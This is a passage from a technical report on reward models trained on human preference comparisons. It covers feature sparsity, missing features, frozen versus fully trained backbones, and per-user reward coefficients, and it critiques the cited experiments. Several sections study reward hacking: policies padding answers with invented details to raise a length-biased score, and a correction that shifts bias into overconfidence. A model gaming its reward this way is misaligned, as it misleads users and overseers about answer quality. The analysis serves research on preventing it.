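Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta whose final layer receives 2,048 features. They froze the backbone and trained a reward head on two collections of comparisons, rm-static (machine-written responses) and SHP (human-written responses). They set β to 0.5/√n, following the theory, and did not tune it. The penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3% over an unpenalised head, and it helped at every sample size. With 800 comparisons from rm-static, the head used about 4.5% of the features (92), and with 3,200 it used 7.5% (about 154). The shares for SHP were almost the same.

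These counts do not show that people's preferences depend on 92 features. An ℓ1 penalty sets some coefficients to zero even when the true coefficients are not sparse, and the number of features in use grew when more data allowed a weaker penalty. Sparsity also depends on how the network represents information, since a quality like politeness may be spread over hundreds of features. Yao and colleagues compared the ℓ1 penalty with a baseline that lacked it, but not with a well-tuned ridge penalty, so some of the gain might come from shrinking coefficients in general. The experiment does show that an unpenalised head makes poor use of the data when comparisons are scarce.

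They also trained all the layers, with the penalty on the final one. The table gives the test accuracies in per cent. Pythia-70M is a much smaller language model.

| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, ℓ1 | SHP, no penalty | SHP, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

The gains of about one percentage point are probably somewhat too high, because each ℓ1 figure uses the value of β, out of 13 tried, with the best average accuracy. The theory also does not cover this case, since the features change during training. Moving from the smallest backbone to the 1B model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 6.3 points, several times the effect of the penalty. This suggests that better features mattered more here than better coefficient estimates, although the backbones also differ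 in other ways.

### A feature that the backbone lacks

All these guarantees assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the available features. More general theories make similar assumptions. For example, *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) works out which classes of reward functions can be learned from preference data when the true reward belongs to the class.

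Now suppose that it does not. A judge cares only about accuracy and never makes a mistake, but the only frozen feature is length. Accuracy and length are jointly normal across responses, with a correlation of 0.6. If we draw two responses at random, the longer one is also the more accurate one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.6)/π ≈ 70.5%

This formula gave the ceilings of 83% and 56% for two linear scores. When two scores have a correlation of 0.6, the angle between them is 53°, so they disagree about which item in a random pair ranks higher with probability 53/180. In regression terms, the out-of-span error is 64% of the variance in accuracy.

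The head still learns to reward length. If we measure length in standard deviations, the best-fitting coefficient is about 0.88, with a standard error of roughly 0.2 after 100 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. But with a single feature, the ranking depends only on the coefficient's sign. A hundred comparisons are almost always enough to get the sign right, so accuracy is still 70.5% after 10,000.

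*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a simulation of a milder version, in which the judge's choices depend on the correct features but the learner sees distorted copies of them. When there are enough comparisons to make the sampling error small, the remaining error is mostly bias from the distortion.

A ceiling of 70.5% would be hard to recognise in practice, because reward models trained on real judgements, such as InstructGPT's, may score only slightly higher. A reward model that scores around 70% may have good features and noisy judges, or a perfect judge and length as its only feature.

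Some preferences don't fit any reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in which people prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce this cycle, so adding features to the reward model would not help here.

### Optimising against the score

Rewarding length is not harmful in itself. Suppose a system generates 16 responses from the same distribution as before and returns the longest. On average, that response is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in length and therefore 1.06 above the mean in accuracy. Choosing the most accurate response would have gained 1.77 in accuracy, but the user is still better off on average than with a random response.

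Optimisation does harm when it changes how the responses are made. Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to pad its answers, and the correlation of 0.6 does not cover padded answers, because the judge was never given any. Each extra standard deviation of length raises the score by 0.88 even if accuracy stays the same. If the model pads its answers with invented details, the score rises while accuracy falls.

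*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a part that tracks what people accept and a spurious part. Optimisation makes outputs that score highly on the spurious part more likely. If the two parts are related differently than they were in the training data, people may accept fewer outputs than before, even though the reward predicted their choices well in training.

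Adding a partly informative feature does not remove the problem. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), preferences depend only on content quality, and the reward model sees length and a noisy measure of quality. Length still receives a positive weight because it carries information about quality that the noisy measure misses. The paper proposes removing the influence of length statistically, which brings its weight close to zero. This works if someone knows that length is the problem and other useful features remain. In the length-only model, it would leave no useful features, and accuracy would drop to 50%.

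Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning against a published reward model, subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens of length. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training on the same reward without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the attempted correction caused the visible damage here.

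Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a bias is gone or has moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. They recommend testing on the optimised policy's outputs. None of the 30 corrections they surveyed was published with the evidence needed to tell whether the bias was gone or had moved.

Another approach is to build test pairs that break the correlation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematics questions, whose correct answers can be just a number or several hundred words of working. A reward model should not score a wrong answer higher just because it is longer. Adding pairs like these to the training data would lower the length coefficient, so padding would raise the reward less, but a frozen backbone would still have no feature for accuracy.

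### Choosing which outputs to compare

An algorithm could address the coverage problem by choosing more informative pairs instead of collecting comparisons passively. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people to compare the pair whose feature difference is least covered by past comparisons. Under this rule, people in their four-response example would next compare A with C or B with D. Both pairs differ in the first feature, which varied in only one of the earlier comparisons.

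Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, developed the idea for reward models. The information a comparison gives about w is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, which also appears in the curvature of the loss. It is large when the two outputs have very different features and the result is still uncertain. Their preferred rule, D-optimality, picks the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the summed information, which minimises the joint uncertainty about all the coefficients. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical rules of this kind, applied to the final layer, gave the best and most stable results.

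However, the calculation assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, so it measures only estimation error. The two earlier responses that differ only in the date of the fall of the Berlin Wall have a feature difference of zero, so D-optimality gives the pair no value and would not select it. A simpler rule, which selects pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 50%, would rank this pair among the most useful and could select it repeatedly without the answers changing w.

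*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a robot ask about features whose importance is still unclear after earlier teaching. This can resolve cases like those in the top two rows of the table of three comparisons, but the method assumes the robot already has a list of candidate features.

When a feature is missing, the choice of pairs can also change which wrong answer the head learns. The best-fitting coefficient on length depends on how length and accuracy vary together in the pairs that people see, and active selection changes those pairs. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) raises a related problem for comparisons made by language models, where errors that cancel out in an ordinary sample may not cancel in an actively chosen one.

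No choice of comparisons can raise the length-only model's accuracy on ordinary pairs above 70.5%, because every positive coefficient produces the same ranking and every negative one reverses it. Active selection could at best reach that ceiling with fewer than a hundred comparisons. If people consistently preferred one of two responses that the model scored as equal, an engineer might suspect a missing feature, but the final layer could not use that evidence until the backbone changed.

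## Training the final layer alone against training every layer

Training only the final layer preserves the features learned in pretraining, but it limits what the model can learn from human comparisons. Training every layer removes that limit but can damage those features, so either approach can perform better.

### How a new head disturbs old features

The coefficients of a new reward head usually start at random values. Kumar and colleagues showed, in theory and on a range of image tasks, that training all the layers from this starting point can distort the pretrained features and make the network worse on unfamiliar inputs. A linear network with one feature illustrates how this happens.

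Suppose the input has two coordinates and the feature is φ(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Pretraining has set both b₁ and b₂ to 1, and the new target is x₁ + x₂, so the feature already equals the target and the correct final-layer coefficient is w = 1. Although x₂ is zero in every training example, linear transfer still finds w = 1, so the network is right for all inputs, including those with a nonzero x₂.

Full fine-tuning trains b₁, b₂ and w together. If the output exceeds the target by e on some example, gradient descent changes b₁ in proportion to −e·w·x₁ and b₂ in proportion to −e·w·x₂. The change to b₂ is always zero, so b₂ stays at 1, while b₁ and w move until w·b₁ = 1, which fits the training data exactly. With tiny steps, b₁² − w² stays constant, for the same reason as in the two-layer network of Tahir and colleagues, and this determines where b₁ and w stop.

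| Starting w | Final b₁ | Final w | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 |

Both outputs should be 1. When w starts at 0, b₁ grows and produces part of the output, so w stops short of its correct value. On inputs like (0, 1), where the feature has not changed, the output is 21% too low. When w starts at 2, the output on those inputs is 82% too high. Held-out examples that resemble the training data would not reveal either problem.

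The same can happen with comparisons. At the start of training, a head with small random coefficients w gives both responses in a pair about the same score, so the factor 1 − σ(r(y) − r(y')) is close to ½ for nearly every pair. Each step therefore pushes the features of the preferred response strongly along w, which is still unrelated to what people want.

One remedy, as the middle row of the table suggests, is to fit the head with the backbone frozen before training all the layers. In this example, fitting the head brings w to 1 and the error to zero, so the later training does not change the features. With imperfect features some error remains, but it comes mainly from what the features cannot express, rather than from the head's random starting values. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* proposes the same order for reinforcement learning.

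The example favours freezing because the pretrained feature was exactly right. If the target were x₁ + 3x₂ and the training examples covered both coordinates, the best coefficient on the frozen feature would be 2, leaving a mean squared error of 2 for independent inputs of variance 1. Full fine-tuning could reduce this error to zero.

### Reward models with 8,000 to 400,000 comparisons

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained reward models from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on comparisons from Unified-Feedback, one of the largest public collections. In one version, they froze the backbone and trained only the head. In another, they also trained the backbone with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and adds small trainable matrices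 to them. LoRA is not strictly full fine-tuning, but it does change the features.

They tested each model on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two unfamiliar sets. HHH Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains people's judgements of answers to a fixed list of questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "regularised" model also trains the backbone, with an extra loss explained in the next part.

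| Comparisons | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Regularised | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Regularised | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
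| 400,000 | Regularised | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 comparisons, training the backbone raised accuracy on familiar pairs by 3.9 points and lowered it on HHH Alignment by 3.7. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of feature distortion. Distortion would produce this pattern, but only HHH Alignment shows a loss, and the two models scored almost the same on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues also report no error bars. On a test of 300 pairs, for example, each score would have a standard error of nearly three points, so a gap of this size could be chance.

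The results are clearer with more data. At 40,000 comparisons, the trained model is ahead on all three tests, and at 400,000 it leads by 8.3 points on familiar pairs and 7.0 on HHH Alignment. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of trainable parameters, which can make use of a large dataset.

On familiar pairs, the frozen model's score rose from 62.2% to 63.9% and then stopped improving, although the last step multiplied the number of comparisons by ten. If 40,000 comparisons had been too few to estimate the coefficients well, the extra data should have helped. Noise in the judgements cannot explain a ceiling of 64% either, because the trained model reached 72% on the same pairs. The frozen features must therefore have lacked something that the judgements depend on, or contained it in a form that the head could not use.

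Poor optimisation is another possible explanation. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for all the models in these experiments, which is ordinary for adjusting a backbone but low for a new head. A convex loss guarantees that training will eventually reach the best coefficients, but not how soon. But the run with 400,000 comparisons had about 50,000 training steps, and the one with 40,000 had about 5,000. If the head had still been far from its optimum after 5,000 steps, ten times as many would probably have improved it. I would still like to see the frozen head trained with a properly tuned learning rate before treating 64% as the limit of these features.

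Gemma 2B is also small by current standards, and Yang and colleagues ran the frozen comparison on no other model. A larger backbone may already compute more of what people care about, so the gap between frozen and trained models could be smaller.

### A text-prediction loss for the backbone

The regularised model in the table has two heads. The new head predicts a reward and the original one predicts the next token, and both read the same hidden states. The training loss is

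(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

with α = 0.01 by default. In the version that worked best, the text loss falls when the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. If a training step makes the hidden states useless for predicting text, the text loss rises and later steps push back, even if the change helped to rank the pairs.

Yang and colleagues motivate this loss by seeking a reward model that is robust to a policy optimized to exploit it. If the policy is penalized for drifting from its starting point, the worst-case policy has an exact formula, which under some assumptions leads to losses on generated text. They then replace the worst-case policy with the separate text head. This makes the method practical, but the derivation no longer proves that the reward model is robust, so that claim rests on the experiments.

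The regularised model beat both the frozen model and the ordinary trained one on all three tests at every dataset size. On HHH Alignment, it beat the ordinary model by between 6 and 9 points. It also needed less data. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with ordinary training dropped from 76.3% to 68.2% when the number of comparisons fell from 400,000 to 40,000. The regularised version with a linear head dropped only from 79.5% to 78.3%.

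Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when a policy is optimised against the reward models' scores. Instead of people, they used a separate reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, as the judge. It labelled 20,000 comparisons for training the other reward models and later scored the responses they selected. When the Mistral-based models chose the best of up to 405 responses, the average gain on the judge's scale was 1.5 with the regularised model and 0.5 with the ordinary one. The team also trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the ordinary reward models, the judge's scores began to fall early in training while the reward models' own scores kept rising. With the regularised model, both scores rose. This was a severe test because PPO ran without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

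These results don't show that preventing distortion caused the improvement. Raising the probability of the preferred response is supervised fine-tuning on that response, so the backbone learned from labelled data as well as from comparisons. Yang and colleagues also tried a text loss that compares the preferred response with the rejected one. With 40,000 comparisons, it helped less, reaching 71.6% on HHH Alignment against 78.7% for the supervised version. They attribute the difference to where each loss comes from in their derivation, but it could also be that training on the preferred responses itself improved the features. Head-first training could separate these explanations, as could a loss that kept the backbone close to its original state without showing it the preferred responses, but their baselines include neither.

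### Preference training with a frozen language model

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, instead keep the language model frozen throughout. Their method, COALA, feeds the model's last hidden state (4,096 numbers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model) to a small network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It trains this network in two convex phases.

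The first phase trains both layers of the small network to classify responses as preferred or not. This problem is normally non-convex, because each ReLU neuron can be on for some examples and off for others, and this pattern changes as the weights change. For a fixed pattern, however, the output is linear in the weights. The method samples a manageable number of patterns and gives each its own group of weights, with constraints that keep the weights consistent with the pattern. A penalty sets most of these groups to zero. The second phase freezes the hidden layer and refits only the last layer, using a form of logistic regression on comparisons.

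For the Llama model, COALA used 17.6% as much computation as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on comparisons without a separate reward model. COALA also ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

Feng and Pilanci then had GPT-4o judge the generated answers against GPT-4's. The table shows the percentage of wins, corrected for length, for three of their training datasets.

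| Model | Method | EduFeedback | IMDb | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | COALA | 24.6 | 24.9 | 20.8 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 24.2 | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Dolphin-7B | COALA | 40.8 | 39.7 | 31.6 |
| Dolphin-7B | DPO | 34.7 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| Llama-8B | COALA | 40.9 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama-8B | DPO | 40.7 | 21.8 | 18.9 |

COALA is ahead in all nine cases, though some of the gaps are tiny. Its answers also won the most votes in a survey of 107 people, with 39.1% on EduFeedback prompts and 42.7% on IMDb prompts. DPO received 28.8% and 24.8%, and the rest went to two other methods.

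The two experiments differ in several ways, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the results for Gemma. Before freezing each language model, Feng and Pilanci gave it one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the dataset used in the experiment, so labelled data had already adapted its features to the task. They also ran versions without this step, but the baselines for their main experiments include it.

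The comparisons may also have been easier to learn. EduFeedback consists of synthetic conversations between a student and a tutor. The tutor's first answer is treated as the preferred response to the student's question, and its next answer, which replies to a later message, as the rejected one. To tell them apart, a model has to judge which answer addresses the question more directly, and a pretrained language model very likely computes that already. IMDb is about whether a film review is positive or negative, which is also easy for such a model. Neither dataset resembles the broad mixture in Unified-Feedback.

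The small network outputs the probability that a response is preferred, not the probability of the next token, so training it does not change what the frozen language model would write. A win rate for generated text therefore depends on both how well the network scores responses and how the system uses those scores, and does not measure the features alone. DPO and COALA also differ in their loss and optimiser, as well as in which weights they train.

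Feng and Pilanci guarantee that training finds the best network on top of the given features, but not that those features are adequate. They expect the method to fall short when the features do not distinguish the two responses, as in subtle questions of creative style, or when the task requires a deep change in how the model generates language.

### Updating a reward model during reinforcement learning

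Even a reward model with good features can become unreliable as reinforcement learning changes the outputs it scores. Retraining the whole model after every round would take a lot of compute, and freezing the backbone and retraining only the head would take less. R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), is close to this but updates more than the head.

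R2M gives the reward model a second source of features, the last-layer hidden states of the policy that wrote the response. An attention module picks out the relevant parts of these states and mixes them with the reward model's own final hidden state. The reward model's own features have all the weight at first, and the policy's features gain weight as training goes on. After each round, R2M trains the attention module and the head but keeps the reward model's backbone frozen. Adding R2M to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat responses, and by 6.3 points on a summarisation task.

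R2M probably needs the additional features, the policy's hidden states, because no person judges the new pairs. It takes the responses to a prompt with the highest and lowest predicted rewards and treats the first as preferred to the second. Huang and colleagues include a head-only update on such pairs as a baseline. Since the reward model's own predictions determine the order of each pair, this update mostly makes the head more confident. If the head was rewarding padded answers, it will go on rewarding them. The policy's hidden states add information about how the outputs are changing, but not about what people would think of the changes.

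Huang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of the reward that is smaller for R2M than for an ordinary reward model. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, since the true error may be well below either bound, so the win rates are better evidence.

### Refitting the final layer to break a correlation

A reward model can rely on the wrong feature even though its backbone computes the right one. In that case, retraining the final layer alone may be enough, and it avoids the risk that training every layer will distort the backbone's features.

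Suppose that a judge cares only about accuracy, as before, and that accuracy has a correlation of 0.6 with length in the training pairs. This time, the frozen backbone computes length and a noisy measure of accuracy, whose noise has the same variance as accuracy itself. The best-fitting head gives the two features nearly equal weight, because length helps make up for the noise. Refitting the head on pairs in which length and accuracy are unrelated reduces the coefficient on length to zero. The table shows how often each head would rank a random pair correctly if the features were jointly normal.

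| Correlation between length and accuracy | Original head | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, as in the original data | 78.5% | 75% |
| 0 | 70% | 75% |
| −0.6, so that false answers tend to be longer | 61% | 75% |

After refitting, the reward model scores 3.5 percentage points lower on familiar pairs and 14 points higher when the correlation reverses. This tradeoff would usually be worthwhile for a reward model used in reinforcement learning, because padding breaks the original correlation. Choosing the pairs for refitting still requires someone to know or guess which feature causes the errors. The backbone must also already have a feature for accuracy.

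Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to weaken such correlations without identifying them in advance. Their reward model converts the hidden state into 1,024 nonnegative features and combines them with nonnegative coefficients. A prior pushes many of the features and coefficients towards zero, much as an ℓ1 penalty would. The researchers hope that the coefficients on superficial features will shrink to zero.

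In their main experiments, they also trained the backbone, again starting from Gemma 2B. On a set of pairs in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score dropped from 0.49 for an ordinary reward model to 0.12, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The new model relies much less on length but still doesn't reliably recognise the better response. Formatting may explain some of the remaining errors.

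Their scores on ordinary tests improved more. With 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, the new model scored 74.2% on held-out pairs, compared with 68.8% for the ordinary one. But the new model also trained with a learning rate five times as high, so the structure of the head may not explain the whole gain. Duan and colleagues list a frozen reward model among their baselines but leave it out of their main results. Their scores for the ordinary model based on Gemma 2B match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal, so the paper is not a second, independent comparison of frozen and trained backbones.

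One of the paper's experiments does seem to isolate the effect of the head. It continued the training of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong published reward model, on a newer set of comparisons. The main text describes this as training all the parameters, but according to the appendix, only the reward head changed. If the appendix is right, a new head raised the score on RewardBench from 93.1% to 93.6%, with the largest gain, 1.3 points, on difficult chat questions. The backbone had already learned from many comparisons, so it plausibly had most of the needed features, leaving room for only small improvements. The experiment did not include an ordinary linear head trained on the same new data, which might have gained as much.

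### Features that a final layer can read but not use

Researchers often check for a feature by training a small model, called a probe, to predict it from the frozen representation. If the probe succeeds, the feature is decodable, but a final layer may still be unable to use it for the new task.

Suppose people like answers of about 200 words and dislike both shorter and longer ones. The backbone computes length exactly, so a probe for length would make no errors. But the preference depends on the distance from 200 words, and a linear head can only reward length or penalise it. If lengths are spread symmetrically around 200 words, the head ranks only half of random pairs correctly, whatever its coefficient.

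Two ReLU neurons would fix this. One outputs the number of words above 200 and the other the number below, and the head gives both a negative coefficient. A head with a hidden layer, like the one in COALA, can therefore succeed on frozen features where a linear head fails. In this report's terms, the hidden layer adds new features, but it computes them from the old ones without changing the language model.

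How to interpret the frozen Gemma model's ceiling of 64% depends on whether its head was linear. Yang and colleagues describe the head as nonlinear in their main text, but their appendix says that all the baselines have a linear head. A nonlinear head would make the result stronger evidence that the features lacked information, because a linear head may have been unable to use some of the information that was there. For models with a trained backbone, which can learn nonlinear transformations itself, they found little need for a hidden layer in the head. The linear version of their regularised model scored higher on RewardBench in three of four settings and was 0.1 points behind in the other.

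Even when the relationship is linear, a probe can be too imprecise to reliably rank responses that are close in accuracy. For example, a probe whose error is a tenth of the normal variation in accuracy between responses explains 99% of the variance and ranks 97% of random pairs correctly. But if two responses differ in accuracy by only a twentieth of that variation, the probe ranks them correctly just 64% of the time, because its error is larger than the difference.

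Reinforcement learning produces many pairs of nearly identical responses. Huang and colleagues observed that responses to the same prompt become more alike late in training, and that the reward model then gives them nearly identical scores. They also found that the policy's hidden states carry information about preferences. Responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, and the gap widened in the deeper layers. However, this gap is an average over many responses, so it does not show that a head could pick the better of two nearly identical ones. Finding out would require testing the head on pairs as close as those the policy produces.

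## Fitting one person's preferences with a few coefficients

A reward model usually learns from many people's comparisons and scores answers the same way for everyone, so it can't suit everyone when people disagree. If 51% prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a system that always gives the more popular answer disappoints the same 49% every time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, by Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses this example to argue for reward models that adapt to each person. Their model uses shared features and fits a few coefficients for each person, so a new user only needs to supply enough comparisons to estimate those coefficients.

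### Shared features, personal coefficients

The reward for person h is

r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt and y the response. In the toy model with length and politeness as its features, one person's coefficients might be (1, 0.5). Someone who likes short, polite answers might have (−1, 2).

Barreto and colleagues call this a reward-feature model and train it in two stages. First, a group of raters compares responses, and each comparison is labeled with an anonymous rater ID. Gradient descent trains all the layers and every rater's coefficients together, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Each comparison updates the shared features and only that rater's coefficients. In the second stage, the features stay fixed, and logistic regression on feature differences gives a new person's w_h.

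The features therefore come from comparisons, not labelled data. An ordinary reward model trains on the same kind of comparisons, and the only extra requirement here is a record of who made each one.

The designer has to choose the number of features. A model with too few can't express how people differ, while one with too many can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, with features that are no use to anyone else.

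### How many raters, and how many comparisons from each

Suppose that m raters judge n comparisons each. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's average loss on these comparisons and its average loss over the whole population. With the loss scaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

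V_within measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more comparisons per person shrinks only the V_within term.

For example, take δ = 0.05, V_within = 0.04 and V_between = 0.01. With 20 raters and 10 comparisons each, the bound is 0.156. Unlimited comparisons from the same 20 people would lower it only to 0.148, because knowing their tastes perfectly doesn't reveal everyone else's. With 200 raters who judge one pair each, the bound is 0.050 for the same total of 200 comparisons.

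Collecting only one comparison per rater would be a bad way to learn the features, although the bound, read literally, implies doing so. The bound applies to a model fixed in advance, and the version for a trained model adds a penalty for the range of models that training can choose from. If every rater has free coefficients and supplies a single comparison, almost any set of features can fit the data perfectly. Learning which preferences go together requires several judgements by the same person. The bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues for many source tasks has a term that shrinks only with the number of examples per task. If each rater counts as a task, the two results together imply a need for many raters and several comparisons from each.

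### Thirteen features and 500 new users

To control how much the raters disagreed, Barreto and colleagues simulated them. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, including its length, its share of adverbs, its share of vowels and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each feature, so 8,192 different users are possible. A user always prefers the response with the higher total score across the features. In the default setting, a user likes each feature with probability 0.7, independently of the other features.

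The responses came from a version of UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with 60,829 training examples and 985 test examples. Sixty simulated raters supplied the training judgements. The reward model started from Gemma 1.1 2B and learned its own features, 32 in the main version, without access to the true 13. The researchers then drew 500 new users, fitted coefficients for each one and measured how often the model predicted their choices on the test examples.

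| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 76.6 |
| 50 | 77.7 |
| 90 | 79.0 |

An ordinary reward model, which did not use the rater labels, scored 62.6%. A new user would be better off with this generic model when only five or fewer comparisons are available, but with ten, the personal coefficients score clearly higher. The figure for 30 comparisons is less certain than the others, with a 99% confidence interval from about 69% to 84%.

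These users never make mistakes, so noisy judgements cannot explain why accuracy levels off below 80%. An agreement of 79% corresponds to an angle of about 38° between the fitted reward and the true one, by the earlier formula for two linear scores. Even 90 comparisons may be too few to fit 32 coefficients well, and some of the 13 features are probably missing from the learned representation or only weakly captured by it. The researchers expected semantic features, such as the use of synonyms, to be the hardest to learn.

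The personal scores were also better for selecting answers. When each model chose its highest-scoring answer from up to 40 new ones, the simulated users preferred the reward-feature model's choice more often, and its lead grew with the number of answers.

### The same update on different features

Barreto and colleagues also froze the ordinary reward model's backbone and refitted its final layer for each new user. The table shows the results for ten comparisons per user.

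| Model | Coefficients fitted per user | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, unchanged | 0 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary reward model, final layer refitted | 1,024 | 62.9 |
| Reward-feature model | 32 | 70.5 |

This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to a direct test of when new coefficients are enough. Both reward models start from the same language model, train on the same responses, and adapt by fitting a linear layer to ten comparisons. The update works well with one model's features but brings no improvement with the other's. The intended difference between the models is whether training took account of who made each judgement.

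The theory of transfer suggests why this matters. Pooling the raters trains the ordinary model on their average taste. Users like every feature with the same probability, so the average coefficients are all equal, and the model can fit that taste with one quantity, the sum of the 13 features. Refitting could then rescale the sum but not remove the adverbs from it, just as the linear network of Tahir and colleagues could only rescale βₛ·x. If the 13 features were independent and normally distributed and had equal variance, ranking responses by their sum would agree with a new user on about 64% of pairs, which is close to the measured accuracy before and after refitting.

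Giving each rater separate coefficients prevents this collapse as long as the raters differ. Task diversity, defined earlier as the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wwᵀ, is 4p(1 − p) for a large group of these raters, where p is the probability of liking a feature. It is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.84 at p = 0.7 and zero when everyone has the same tastes.

But the refit may have failed because it had too little data for so many coefficients. Ten comparisons provide no evidence about at least 1,014 of the 1,024 directions in the ordinary model's final layer, while the reward-feature model had only 32 coefficients to fit. Both models also used the same very low learning rate, which may have suited one better. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters can't capture the variation between people. The result is equally compatible with features that capture this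 variation but spread it over too many dimensions for ten comparisons to identify. Reducing the 1,024 features to 32 before refitting, or supplying thousands of comparisons per user, would help separate the two explanations.

Refitting more than the final layer didn't help. A nonlinear network with three hidden layers on a frozen backbone reached 55.4% with ten comparisons per user and 57.1% with a hundred, probably because it had too many parameters to learn.

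The researchers also tested two 2024 language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, by putting a user's ten comparisons in the prompt. The models' predictions were no better than chance. However, the researchers had instructed them to act as an impartial judge and be as objective as possible, which is a poor instruction for predicting one person's preferences. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) also argues against relying on the prompt alone, and proposes updating some of the reward model's weights for each user at test time.

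### Reward models in place of users

A formula determines the synthetic users' tastes, so Barreto and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which published reward models acted as the users. They used eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM, a dataset that already contains reward models' scores. In each round they left one reward model out, learned features from the choices of the others and fitted coefficients for the missing one with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or significantly beat the ordinary model and its refitted version in most cases, but its advantage was less consistent than with synthetic users.

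The smaller gains here are not surprising. Each of these reward models was trained on many people's preferences, which averaged out much of the individual variation. Also, only seven or nine "raters" remained to learn features from. The researchers expect a larger advantage with the real people behind these models. That is plausible, but real people also make noisier choices, which could reduce the advantage.

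The researchers also tested only contested pairs, dropping every pair on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority. On the remaining pairs, always choosing the majority's preference would match a reward model's preference, on average, at most 62.5% of the time with eight models and at most 70% with ten. The gains were therefore measured where a shared score works worst, and would be smaller on an ordinary mix of pairs.

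### Comparisons from real people

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) independently developed almost the same model in *LoRe* and tested it on real people's judgements. They froze a published reward model, whose final layer receives 4,096 features, and used many people's comparisons to learn a small set of weighted sums of those features. These sums are the shared features. A new user's coefficients must be non-negative and add up to 1, so the model can represent someone who dislikes long answers only if one of the shared features favours short ones.

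In one dataset, 40 annotators compared Reddit summaries. The other, PRISM, contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on conversations with 21 language models. Half of the annotators in each test were new to the model. The table shows accuracy for these new annotators, in per cent.

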